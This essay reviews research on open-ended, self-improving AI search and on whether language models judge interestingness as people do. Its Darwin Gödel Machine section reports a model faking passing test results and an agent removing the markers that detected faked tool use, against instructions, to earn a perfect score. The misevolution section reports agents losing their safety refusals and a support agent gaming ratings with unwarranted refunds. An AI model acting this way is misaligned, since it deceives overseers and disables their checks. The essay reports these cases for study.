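*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own program. The system starts with an archive containing one simple agent. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favouring versions that score well on a coding benchmark and have few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test, proposes an improvement and writes it. The new version then takes the test and joins the archive if it can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. Only the code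 around the agent's language model had changed.

Which versions had descendants depended on their benchmark scores and how many offspring they already had. Zhang, Hu and colleagues mention keeping only the most interesting agents as an idea for future work.

The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes pretended to run tests. It wrote out the command and a made-up result in which every test passed, and later treated that result as real. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, by Sakana AI, which built the system with Clune's laboratory, describes this as the system hacking its reward. The research paper links it to very long inputs to the model, so the search may simply have inherited the fault from the model.

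A clearer case of gaming followed when the researchers asked the system to fix the fault and gave it a score to maximise. Their software added special markers to the log whenever the agent used a tool, so markers in the model's own text showed that it was faking tool use. Over 150 rounds, one version reached 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications, but it did so by removing the markers, against explicit instructions, which left the detector unable to catch faked tool use. The researchers had already hidden the detection code from the agent because this kind of cheating was more common when the agent could see the code.

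Zhang, Hu and colleagues take the episode as support for the argument behind OMNI, that searches optimizing a number tend to go wrong. It does support that argument, but a judge of what is interesting might well have approved the same change. The agent had replaced the markers with a neater, more structured way of recording tool use, which could easily seem new and worthwhile. According to Sakana AI, the researchers caught the change because the archive kept a traceable record of every modification.

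Later work on this design has continued to use formulas. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive a clade (an agent and its descendants) is as a whole.

### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed all human-made tasks from this stage of training. They argue that such tasks take a lot of work to produce, and that an AI that had overtaken us might learn little from them. In their system, one language model invents short programming puzzles and tries to solve them, and ordinary software runs the code to check the answers.

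The model earns a reward for inventing a puzzle that it can solve only some of the time. If its average success rate on the puzzle is s, the reward is 1 − s, except that a puzzle it never solves earns nothing. A puzzle solved in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one solved in six earns 0.25. The prompt also asks for puzzles that differ from earlier ones. This setup selects puzzles for difficulty and variety, and no judge considers whether they are worth solving.

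The method improved the models' mathematics and coding, and the trained models beat others that had learned from tens of thousands of human-made examples. But when Zhao and colleagues used the method to train a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, it occasionally produced reasoning that worried them. They call this the "uh-oh moment" and recommend research on safety-aware training. Alarming words in one small model's reasoning are weak evidence about what it would do, and the puzzles gave it little opportunity to act on them.

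### Misevolution

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, provide much better evidence. They tested a range of self-improving systems for misevolution, in which a system's own improvements lead to unintended harmful behaviour. The table lists six of the systems and what chose the tasks or experiences each one learned from.

| System | What chose its tasks | What happened |
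|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Difficulty for the model itself | Safe responses became steadily rarer during training |
| AgentGen | A model that generated varied environments and planning tasks | Its score on a safety test fell |
| SEAgent, which operates a computer | Its own recent failures | It began carrying out harmful instructions it had refused before |
| SE-Agent, which writes code | A fixed coding benchmark | Refusals of harmful requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent |
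| AFlow, which redesigns its own workflow | A fixed coding benchmark | Refusals fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent |
| A customer-service agent with a memory | Simulated customer requests | After about 60 rounds its behaviour suddenly became unsafe |

The customer-service agent is a simple example of a reward that differs from the intended goal. Its owners would want it to treat customers fairly, but its feedback consisted of customer ratings. Between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on, it treated refunds as the way to get good ratings.

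AFlow's problem was less obvious. Its final workflow wrote three answers to each request and picked one, and the selection step favoured detailed answers. For a malicious request, the most detailed answer can be the most harmful. In one case, the workflow rejected a harmless simulation and chose code that would have contacted an attacker's server.

The most important result for human anchoring comes from the systems that retrained their own models. Shao and colleagues found that safety declined even when the training data contained nothing explicitly unsafe. This is direct evidence that training on good tasks doesn't guarantee a good agent. A judge could have read every puzzle in that data, found them all harmless and worthwhile, and still have ended up with a model more willing to help with harmful requests.

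Repairs only partly restored safety. After its self-training, one Absolute Zero model gave safe responses 59.5 per cent of the time. Extra safety training raised this to 62.75 per cent, still below the model's rate before self-training. Telling SE-Agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules brought its refusal rate back up to 66.9 per cent, well short of the original 99.4 per cent.

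Refusing harmful requests is only one part of safety. None of the selection rules in the table is based on whether a task is interesting, so the results don't show whether a judge of interest would have slowed the decline, made no difference or made it worse. To find out, researchers could run Absolute Zero twice from the same starting model, once as it is and once with a judge of interest filtering the puzzles, and compare how often the two versions give safe responses as training goes on. Shao and colleagues already took that measurement every ten steps for the unfiltered version.

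## Is what people find interesting the same as what they value?

One argument for human anchoring is that people's judgements of what is interesting carry some information about their values. How much depends on how closely interest and value are correlated. Interest is a reaction that makes someone look longer or ask more questions. Valuing something means wanting it to exist or continue, so people can be fascinated by things they don't value and even want to get rid of.

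### What makes something interesting

Psychologists disagree about whether interest is a kind of pleasure. *Comparing Two Appraisal Models of Interest* (Turner, 2006) compares two appraisal theories, which trace each emotion to a quick and often unconscious evaluation of what is happening. In 1985, the psychologists Smith and Ellsworth asked people to recall times when they had felt various emotions, and concluded that interest comes mainly from finding a situation pleasant and worth attention and effort. Paul Silvia, who supervised Turner's thesis, proposed in 2005 that it is enough for something to seem new and complex and for the person to feel able to understand it.

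Silvia tested the second appraisal by giving people an obscure modern poem. Those who also received an explanation of its meaning found it more interesting. In another test, people picked the most interesting shape from a set of random polygons with between 4 and 160 sides. Those who felt able to understand complex art tended to pick more complex shapes. Complexity did not predict which shapes people picked as the most enjoyable.

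Later measurements show a similar difference between interest and pleasure. In *Aesthetic Emotions and Aesthetic People*, people's ratings of novelty predicted their interest with a coefficient of 0.39, but their pleasure with one of only 0.08. Understanding predicted both equally, at 0.28. New things that people did not understand tended to confuse them instead.

Silvia's two appraisals closely resemble novelty and learnability, the two conditions in Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness. On his account, people can find something interesting without considering whether it is good. A judge that copied this reaction perfectly would have no basis for rejecting a new and understandable way of hurting people.

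### Why people look at unpleasant things

Turner tested whether things must be pleasant to be interesting by showing 77 psychology students 13 paintings. Six were calm, such as Monet's water lilies, and seven were disturbing, such as Goya's picture of Saturn eating his children. The students found the more novel and complex paintings more interesting but less enjoyable. Overall, how much they enjoyed a painting was almost unrelated to how interesting they found it.

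In a second experiment, 83 students looked at 20 paintings on a screen for as long as they liked, without knowing that the computer was timing them. They spent longer on the paintings they found interesting, while enjoyment made no clear difference to viewing time. This time, though, interest rose with enjoyment, by about half a point for each extra point of enjoyment.

Turner concludes from both experiments that paintings become more interesting as they become more disturbing. This conclusion rests on comparing paintings that a student enjoyed equally, which makes the overall link in the second experiment look stronger than it was. Among equally enjoyable paintings in that experiment, each extra point of interest went with 0.575 more points of disturbingness. But more interesting paintings also tended to be more enjoyable (a correlation of 0.49), and each extra point of enjoyment went with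 0.963 fewer points of disturbingness. If interest and enjoyment ratings varied by similar amounts, the overall link was about 0.575 − (0.963 × 0.49), or 0.10. The same calculation gives 0.36 for the first experiment. By these estimates, disturbing paintings were clearly more interesting in the first experiment but hardly more so in the second. Still, a painting could be both disturbing and interesting, which is enough to show that interest is different from liking.

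Many people find Goya's painting of Saturn eating his son interesting and value it, but would be horrified by the real event. An open-ended search can lose that distinction because it may produce the thing itself instead of a picture of it. If an AI judge has learned from crime novels that poisonings are interesting, it is harmless when choosing plots but could steer the search toward poisons when choosing chemistry problems.

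Outside the laboratory, interest has more to do with what people like and want. Dukes, Audrin and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing competing characterizations suggests there might be more than one type*, ran four studies with 993 people in total. In one, 41 people kept a diary for a week, recording at least two interesting things a day. Pleasantness was by far the best predictor of how interesting something was, and relevance to the person's goals also predicted it. Once the researchers accounted for these two factors, novelty and the ability to cope did not detectably improve the prediction. This gives the safety thesis some support, since a judge that copied the diary-keepers' interests would lean towards things they liked.

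But something can be relevant to a person's goals because it threatens those goals. In the fourth study, 496 people answered an online questionnaire about a recent event that had interested them. Of the five appraisals, only goal relevance reliably predicted how intense the experience was. Participants rated goal relevance partly by answering whether the event would have important consequences for them, and a fire in the building would score as high on that question as a job offer.

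Dukes and colleagues also found signs of different kinds of interest. The diary entries fell most plausibly into three groups. One resembled the satisfaction of working on a manageable task, such as a sudoku. Another resembled watching a documentary. The third involved relatively high novelty and also conflict with social norms. The researchers tentatively call it morbid interest and compare it to drivers slowing down to look at a car accident. In the fourth study, 91 participants fitted a similar profile, while 266 fitted a mixture of the other two.

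People's interest in something seems to be a fairly good sign that it matters to them, but a much poorer sign of whether they want more of it.

### Boredom as part of what people value

Even so, two 2009 essays by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, *In Praise of Boredom* and *Value is Fragile*, give a reason to think that a human sense of the interesting is essential. He argues that the human kind of boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over, is part of what makes a future worth having. He imagines a mind with almost all human values except this one. It might work out the best experience and replay it until the end of time. Every repetition could be as happy as the first, but most people would still feel that nearly everything of value had been lost.

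Yudkowsky argues that the usefulness of exploring doesn't mean every intelligent mind would get bored, because a mind that explores only to gather information has no reason to continue once it has enough. Suppose a diner has a thousand evenings, wants only the highest total enjoyment and never tires of a dish. She might spend thirty evenings trying restaurants and the other 970 eating the best dish she had found. More exploring would mean giving up good dinners and would rarely turn up a better dish. By the same reasoning, an AI that wanted novelty only as a means to another goal would eventually stop looking for it.

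An AI would also need roughly the human standard for what counts as "the same thing". Otherwise, even if it disliked exact repetition, it could still fill the future with the same silverware in different arrangements.

Not everyone will share the intuition behind the argument. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters would see nothing missing from a perfect moment repeated endlessly. Many people are also content with the same walk and the same breakfast for forty years, although few would want the whole future to consist of that routine.

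If Yudkowsky is right, a good future needs something like a human sense of the interesting, but that may not be enough. *Value is Fragile* argues that human value has many parts and that leaving out even one, such as boredom, could ruin the result. A mind with human boredom but no compassion might produce an endless variety of cruelties.

The argument is also about what a powerful AI itself wants, whereas OMNI's judge only chooses training tasks. An agent trained on varied, interesting tasks could still have no objection to repetition.

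### Famous problems in mathematics

A search guided by human interest can also miss what people value without producing anything dangerous. Mathematicians have a well-developed sense of which open problems are interesting, and in 2026 AI systems began solving those problems faster than people could absorb the solutions.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026, *After Math*). Three days later, Tao published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics (Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). The signatories, who include Tao, accept that AI can now solve major problems. But they object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that companies may undermine that understanding by using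 famous problems as a benchmark.

According to the declaration, solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insights. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution until students could learn it from a textbook. Supervisors also set problems mainly to develop their students' skills. A problem's fame was a good guide to value because of how people solve problems and what they do afterwards. An AI can find a correct proof without any of this happening.

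An AI benchmark can select problems that people find interesting without requiring anyone to understand the solutions. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that mathematicians propose the benchmark's open problems and an editorial board reviews them, with "Moderately Interesting" as the lowest acceptable grade. Software must also be able to check the solutions, so that people don't have to read every AI-generated proof. Epoch AI regards progress on these problems as an advance in human mathematical knowledge, but a model could solve one without any human learning why the answer is true.

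*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and, on 6 October, released results on 372 of them. Ninety of the 372 were on a list of the 500 problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average.

The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Calegari, who said that no one had imagined proving this without also proving the Riemann hypothesis, a stronger statement about the same zeros. The 199-page paper introduces a new sieve, but its stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible. The result is extremely important, yet its proof didn't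 require the breakthrough people had expected to come with it.

*The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) explains why a correct proof may add little to understanding. AI proofs sometimes contain important new ideas, but they are often messy, poorly motivated and full of needless calculation, which makes them miserable to work through. Cohn gives the human precedent of Mochizuki's purported proof of the ABC conjecture, which, even if valid, has had limited influence because other mathematicians have not been able to understand it fully. By contrast, when Maryna Viazovska solved a problem Cohn had worked on for many years, her solution opened up new research that he could join.

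Some mathematicians reject the declaration's account of what their subject is for. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, describes a spectrum from people who mainly want to solve problems and treat understanding as the means, to people who mainly want to understand and treat problems as the means. He doesn't want to tell a large share of mathematicians, himself included, that they have the wrong temperament. For someone who just wants to know the answers, a model that solves famous problems has delivered much of the value.

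Some of the solutions do contain ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer calls two of them "deeply creative" because they apply a technique from his own work to two problems that could hardly be more different. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians could do many new things with the ideas in all 372 papers once they understood them. That also supports the declaration's main point, since someone still has to understand the ideas.

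Two replies to the declaration, published together as *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), raise further doubts. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested. M. Levent Doğan argues that universities have long rewarded people for publishing more papers, so it is strange to blame machines for becoming very good at producing output. If he is right, a judge trained on mathematicians' choices could copy a mistake people were already making.

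OpenAI's model worked on problems it was given, so this was not an open-ended search. It is still a useful case for the safety thesis, because mathematicians had long found many of those problems interesting. A model with exactly their taste would probably have chosen many of the same problems, and people would still have had to work to understand the proofs.

### Scoring interest, benefit and harm separately

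An invented example shows what can happen when a search selects tasks only by how interesting they are. An automated biology laboratory has to choose among three tasks, and a panel of experts has scored each from 0 to 10.

| Task | Interest | Benefit | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a soil bacterium that breaks down a common plastic | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Find out what would make a mild animal virus spread easily between people | 9 | 3 | 10 |
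| Check whether an old, cheap vaccine still works after a month in a warm cupboard | 2 | 9 | 1 |

A filter that admits every task with an interest score of at least 6 accepts the bacterium and the virus and labels the vaccine boring. If learning progress is equal on all three and the laboratory uses OMNI's weights, the vaccine gets one-thousandth of the weight of each of the others. The virus then gets just under 50 per cent of the laboratory's effort, and the vaccine gets 0.05 per cent. The virus would get only a third if the laboratory chose at random, so in this case the filter makes the search more dangerous.

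If the scores were different and most of the dangerous tasks were dull, the same filter would make the search safer. Its effect on safety depends on how often the tasks that a particular search can reach are both interesting and dangerous.

Combining the scores into one total is also risky, because a high benefit can offset a serious hazard. Interest plus benefit minus hazard gives 13 for the bacterium, 10 for the vaccine and 2 for the virus, which sensibly puts the virus last. If the panel then decides that the virus research could also help vaccine designers and raises its benefit from 3 to 10, its total rises to 9, nearly level with the vaccine test, although it is just as dangerous as before. A fixed limit avoids this by rejecting any task with a hazard score above, say, 4, however interesting or useful it is. Sheth and colleagues warn that models of interestingness may be misaligned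 with human values, and they define acceptable safety with a similar limit on expected harm.

To apply such a limit, the checker needs to know who could get hurt if the task succeeded, how badly, how likely that is, and what other people could do with the result. A judge of whether the task is interesting can ignore these questions. What other people could do with the result is especially hard to judge from a description of the task, because the person who misuses a discovery may have had no part in making it.

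The checker should also examine boring tasks, because OMNI still practises them occasionally, and even deleting old files can do serious damage if the agent deletes the wrong ones. Someone also has to test the agents that the search produces, since the models that Shao and colleagues studied could become less safe even on harmless data.

A language model could do some of this work, perhaps even the same model that judges interest. Its operators would do better to ask about harm in a separate prompt, because a model asked for one overall verdict might let how exciting an idea is offset how dangerous it is.

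With the hazard limit in place, the laboratory drops the virus and spends 99.9 per cent of its effort on the bacterium. The vaccine test, which has the highest benefit score of the three, gets the remaining 0.1 per cent. To give the vaccine test more, the laboratory would also need to consider benefit, because a check for harm can only remove tasks.

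## How well do language models' judgements of interest match people's?

The safety thesis and the bias thesis both assume that a language model finds roughly the same things interesting as people do. If it doesn't, a search guided by the model isn't following human taste, and any blind spots in the search come from the model. OMNI's experiments couldn't test this assumption because they compared the model with a list the researchers had written. Other researchers have since compared models with people's ratings and choices, mostly in mathematics and scientific research.

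### Agreement with the average person

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) recruited 63 people online with some college-level mathematics and showed them problems from American school competitions. Some problems were unchanged, and others had a change such as larger numbers or an extra step. Participants thought about each problem for at least a minute, then rated how interesting and how difficult it was from 0 to 100. Twelve language models rated the same set of 18 problems, 20 times each.

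The researchers averaged the ratings for each problem and compared the models' averages with the human ones using R², the square of the correlation between them. An R² of 0 means that a straight-line fit to a model's averages doesn't help predict the human averages, and an R² of 1 means that it predicts them perfectly. The models scored between 0.48 and 0.78, so their averages accounted for 48 to 78 per cent of the variation in the human averages from problem to problem.

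Those scores are better than they look, because people don't agree perfectly either. When Mishra and colleagues repeatedly split the human ratings at random into two halves, the averages of one half predicted those of the other with an R² of 0.72. Some of the variation depends on who happened to take part, which a model can't be expected to predict. A model that reaches 0.72 does about as well as a second group of similar people would, so this figure is a practical ceiling. The best models could still pass it, because the researchers compared them with the average of all the participants, which is steadier than the average of half.

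The experiment was small, and the uncertainty range for the human figure is 0.53 to 0.87. One of the 18 problems, "What is 28 + 13?", was there to catch careless participants. If it was included in the R² calculation, such an easy problem could have noticeably raised the agreement.

Gangloff used choices mathematicians had already made. Mathlib, a shared library of computer-checkable mathematics, contains about 237,000 theorems written by hand. Its contributors have marked 3,205 of them as the main results of their files. Some theorems also appear on curated lists, such as a list of 100 famous theorems, and some have names, such as Fermat's little theorem. A language model, Qwen2.5-32B, read each theorem's statement with the name hidden and rated its significance from 0 to 9. For comparison, Gangloff fitted a simple formula to measurable features, such as the length of the proof relative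 to the statement and the number of earlier results the theorem depends on.

The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a higher score to a theorem that contributors marked as a main result than to an unmarked theorem from the same area of mathematics. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge gets 1.

| What mathematicians did with the theorem | Language model | Features | Both together |
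|---|---|---|---|
| Marked it as a main result | 0.759 | 0.783 | 0.813 |
| Put it on a curated list | 0.814 | 0.833 | 0.871 |
| Gave it a name | 0.767 | 0.830 | 0.844 |

The language model therefore ranked about 76 of every 100 pairs of the first kind correctly. It was at a disadvantage because the features included information about the proofs. When the model was also given the proofs, it roughly matched the features on main results and named theorems and did better than them on curated lists. Combining the model and the features still worked better than using either alone, so each added some information that the other lacked.

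The model's lead on curated lists was no larger for landmark theorems than for topics from an undergraduate course, which suggests that it did not come from remembering famous statements. Gangloff concludes that the model's special knowledge is of the canon, the results that mathematicians teach, survey and list as landmarks. The canon reflects human judgement, but only of mathematics that people have already sorted through, and there is no canon for conjectures that a search invents itself. The model can judge new work to some extent, though. It was no worse at picking out the results that authors put in their introductions when the papers had appeared after its release.

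Agreement is weaker for research ideas. In *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) asked 110 research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society to rate projects that GPT-4 had written for them, each combining the leader's recent work with another researcher's. The 4,451 ratings averaged 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the most common rating was 1.

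GPT-4o then compared nearly 3,000 of the ideas in pairs, without access to the ratings, and the researchers turned its choices into a ranking with a method like the one used to rank chess players. When ratings of 4 or 5 counted as interesting, GPT-4o had an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.60 for the older GPT-3.5. A small neural network reached 0.63 after training on the leaders' ratings, without access to the text of the ideas.

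In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a much newer model also fell well short of experts. Given 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, Anthropic's Fable 5 picked the experienced researchers' preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time. Chance would give 50 per cent, and Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would manage 77. They reached that level of human agreement by having the researchers discuss their differences and by keeping only the judgements the researchers felt strongly about. Experts would presumably agree less often on less clear-cut proposals.

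### One taste or many?

A model can match a group's average rating without matching the rating of anyone in it. If half the group rates a problem 20 and the other half rates it 80, a model that always answers 50 matches the average exactly.

Mishra and colleagues measured this kind of mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of points the ratings in one set would have to move to turn it into the other. In the example, it is 30. The distance between the two halves of the human ratings was 9.5, and the models' distances from the human ratings ranged from 12.4 to 21.9. Pooling the answers of four models reduced the distance to about the human level.

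Of the single models, Mistral 7B came closest to people's spread of answers, though it was one of the weakest in the study. GPT-5 and o3 were among the furthest away. Mistral's human-like spread may have been little more than randomness, which a model can produce without having learned anything about how people's tastes differ. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and lowering it from 1.0 to 0.3 raised Mistral's distance from 12.4 to 19.0.

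The models' reasons for finding a problem interesting also matched people's poorly. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Mishra and colleagues asked 48 contestants how important various qualities, such as a simple and elegant statement, were in making a problem interesting. The contestants disagreed about every quality, with some thinking it unimportant and others very important. The researchers put the same questions to each model 50 times, and most models gave only one or two different answers per question.

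How much this matters depends on how far tastes differ, and Gangloff found little difference among mathematicians. The study fitted one set of weights to the choices of three groups (contributors who mark main results, curators of lists and people who name theorems) and compared it with weights fitted to each group separately. For main results, the AUROC was 0.758 with shared weights and 0.783 with separate ones. Chance gives 0.5, so the shared weights kept 91 per cent of the performance above chance (0.258/0.283). They kept 98 per cent for named theorems and 99 per cent for curated lists.

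Separate weights for each area of mathematics, such as algebra or probability, predicted no better than pooled weights, so there was no sign that specialists in different areas value different things. Individual authors did have small preferences of their own, which were stable from one half of their papers to the other.

The 91 to 99 per cent covers only the part of taste that the features can express. If two groups disagreed about the beauty of an argument, and no feature measured beauty, these figures would not show the disagreement. The groups also consist of trained mathematicians choosing among finished theorems. Gu and Krenn's group leaders, who came from many sciences, tended to give lower ratings to projects that paired them with someone from a more distant field. They may have found such projects dull or preferred ideas close to their own work, and the study can't separate the two.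 In either case, a project that interests a chemist may bore a physicist, and a single score for how interesting it is would have to favour one of them or fall in between.

### Shared interest and objective interest

Mathematicians might agree on which theorems are interesting because those theorems have a quality that makes them so, or because their teachers taught them to admire the same things. We can't tell which from agreement within one community, so Gangloff separates shared interest from objective interest. Interest is shared when one set of weights works nearly as well for everyone in a group as their own weights would. It is more objective the further those weights hold outside the group, for example in other libraries or later years.

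To test this, Gangloff applied the weights fitted to Mathlib to two other libraries, whose contributors use different logical systems and conventions. In Metamath, the Mathlib weights predicted which theorems are on the list of 100 famous ones with an AUROC of 0.769, almost as well as weights fitted to Metamath itself (0.778). In HOL Light, they predicted which theorems are named after a person better than weights fitted to HOL Light did (0.749 against 0.715). In all three libraries, curators favour theorems that have short statements but long proofs and that rest on a long chain of earlier results.

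The weights did worse than chance (AUROC 0.416) on theorems with other kinds of names, which in Metamath are mostly elementary rules such as the commutative law. Weights fitted to Metamath reached 0.691. People name these rules for different reasons than they admire deep theorems.

Gangloff considers full objectivity out of reach, since the only communities available for testing are humans doing mathematics today. If a language model passed every one of these tests, that would show that its taste is widely shared among humans, but not whether a different kind of mind would share it.

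### Judging what a search produces

Most of the material in these tests came from people, or from models writing with a particular person in mind. An open-ended search has to judge new tasks and ideas that a machine has made for its own use, and the evidence that models judge these as people would is weaker.

Mishra and colleagues had three language models write 90 competition problems and removed the invalid ones. Another 30 people then rated some of the rest without knowing who had written them. Their average ratings for the three models' problems ranged from 59 to 63 out of 100. The language models' ratings correlated weakly at best with the human ones. The highest correlation was 0.336 (R² = 0.11), which could be due to chance with so few problems. Models that had agreed well with people about human-written problems had no detectable advantage on these.

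One possible reason is that machine-written problems are unlike the problems on which the models know people's opinions. When the researchers mapped the problems by text similarity, the machine-written ones mostly fell in different regions from the human-written ones. Another possible reason is that the new set contained nothing as plainly dull as 28 + 13, so any agreement would have been harder to detect.

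A search also has to distinguish a worthwhile result from a pointless variation on it. Gangloff took 1,467 theorems that mathematicians had singled out and had a language model write dull versions of them, such as special cases and weaker statements. With the most trivial versions left out, the judge ranked the real theorem first in 45 per cent of cases, which is better than the 26 per cent expected from a random choice but means it usually put a dull version first.

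The judge did worst on definitions. Given one definition that Mathlib's contributors had marked as important and one they hadn't, it picked the marked one 55 per cent of the time. A definition's use in later results was a better guide to its importance, with an AUROC of 0.677. For theorems, adding information about later use to the features didn't improve the predictions. This may be because a theorem can be interesting for what it contains. Definitions are clear examples of stepping stones, since they are valuable mainly for the theorems they make possible. Gangloff suggests that a system could keep new definitions provisionally and see whether they prove useful. A search with an archive could do that, but only if its judge didn't reject the definitions first.

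Qwen2.5-32B is an old model, and a current one might do better, but newer judges still have faults. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites other studies from 2026 in which model judges disagreed with experts about novelty and rated unsound ideas as sound.

In their own experiment, they gave six language models the research literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with 2026 papers from the same areas. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18 per cent as well as the papers matched each other. The proposals often addressed the same problems as the papers, for the same reasons, but rarely used the same methods.

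Models' proposals that differ from human work could be ideas people have overlooked. To find out, Zhong and colleagues asked eleven reviewers to rate proposals and papers without telling them which was which. Proposals that resembled no human paper scored 47 out of 100 for expected success, while papers that resembled no proposal scored 72. The reviewers seem to have thought that the models' more unusual ideas were mostly worse.

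This comparison has several weaknesses. The reviewers guessed that 86 per cent of the proposals came from AI, so prejudice against AI could have affected their scores. They might also share the blind spots of the researchers whose papers they were reading. Most of the models were small or inexpensive. Llama 4 Scout's proposals matched the most human ideas but got the lowest ratings of the six, so choosing what people would choose doesn't guarantee good ideas.

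### Training a judge on people's choices

Training might give a model human taste even if prompting doesn't. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected about 720,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and period, and trained models to predict from the titles and abstracts which paper in each pair had more citations. Training raised the accuracy of a model with 30 billion parameters from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a much larger model without this training, scored 81.6 per cent.

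The trained model correctly judged 83 per cent of pairs published after the training period, and it improved at predicting which of two conference papers had received better reviews. A version trained only on computer science also improved in mathematics and physics. What researchers collectively reward evidently follows a pattern that a model can learn.

But citations are a doubtful measure of interest. Gu and Krenn compared projects built on random pairs of concepts with projects built on pairs that a program predicted would attract many citations. The group leaders rated the projects from random pairs slightly more interesting, at 2.45 against 2.35. The difference is small and could be chance. If it is real, a judge trained on citations would slightly favour projects that these experts found less interesting.

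Tong and colleagues also used a smaller citation judge to train a model that proposes research ideas. Three other language models preferred the trained model's ideas to those of its untrained version about 80 per cent of the time. No people rated the ideas, so the result doesn't show whether researchers would want to pursue them.

### Taste measured by results

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured whether the experiments a model chooses lead to good results, not whether the model agrees with people. The model under test describes an experiment, a separate coding agent carries it out, and the model uses the result to decide what to try next. The paper compared how much computing time models and human experts needed to reach the same score on eight AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each task, with an uncertainty range of 1.15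 to 4.37.

Models can beat experts on this test and still disagree with them about which proposals are worthwhile. TasteVal supplies the problem and a score to improve, so a model can succeed by finding whatever raises the score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the human level to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, but it would matter for open-ended search, which has no final score to work towards.

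The test offers little support for human anchoring, because a model with no human tastes could do well on it. It also doesn't show models succeeding with ideas foreign to people. A language model identified no truly new component in 540 of the models' final submissions. Most of the better submissions combined or adapted published methods, as did most of the human experts' submissions.

### The model's own preferences

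Some of a model's preferences don't seem to come from people's tastes. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested models on choices between two candidates and reports that swapping their order changes many models' answers. The effect can be extreme in small models. Tong and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right paper in both orders. Tossing a coin each time would score 25 per cent, but one small model scored 5 per cent before training, most likely because it usually chose by position. Researchers can cancel this effect by asking every question twice, once in each order.

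A link between interest and difficulty would be harder to remove. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, the R² between a person's ratings of interest and difficulty averaged 0.47. For reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, it was about 0.9 or higher. Part of the gap may come from the method, since averaging a model's repeated answers removes noise that a single person's ratings still contain. But if most of the gap is real, asking such a model for an interesting problem is close to asking for a hard one. The model would then act much like the formula in Absolute Zero, which rewarded puzzles for being difficult. It would also undervalue a kind of problem that Olympiad contestants often praised, those with elegant solutions that need no advanced techniques.

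A model might also favour machine-written ideas because they resemble its own. In a search where one model proposes tasks and another judges them, this preference could pull the results further from human taste with every round while the scores stayed high. There is little evidence of it in judgements of interest. Mishra and colleagues found that the three OpenAI models they tested gave very similar ratings, with an average correlation of 0.95, so a judge may well approve of what a closely related model proposes. But this doesn't show that the judge would favour a machine's idea over an equally good human one. Tong and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and two other models vote on contests that included the models' own ideas, but the study reports majority votes, which can't show whether any model favoured its own ideas.

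Gu and Krenn's data would allow a better test. Six group leaders rated 148 ideas by doctoral students, 100 by GPT-4 and 160 by GPT-5.2 without knowing who had written which. The average ratings were almost the same, at 2.47, 2.50 and 2.58. A language model could rank the same 408 ideas. If it consistently placed the machine-written ones higher, that would show a preference the experts didn't have.

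Even without such a preference, a model's judgements of interest probably become less tied to people's as a search goes on. Models come close to the average person's judgement on familiar, human-made problems, but much less close on problems written by machines. OMNI-EPIC starts with three tasks described by people, but after 200 rounds a language model has written nearly everything in its archive. A model judging new tasks against that archive has little human-made material to compare them with, so its choices may depend more on its own habits than on what people find interesting.

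## Which human blind spots does the search inherit, and can it get past them?

A language model that shares people's taste will probably share some of their blind spots. According to the bias thesis, a loop reinforces these blind spots. People neglect a subject, perhaps only because it is awkward to study, and write little about it. A model trained on their writing has few examples of people caring about the subject, so it rates tasks in that area as dull, and a search that relies on the model avoids them. The search's results then become part of the written record used to train later models, which makes that record more lopsided.

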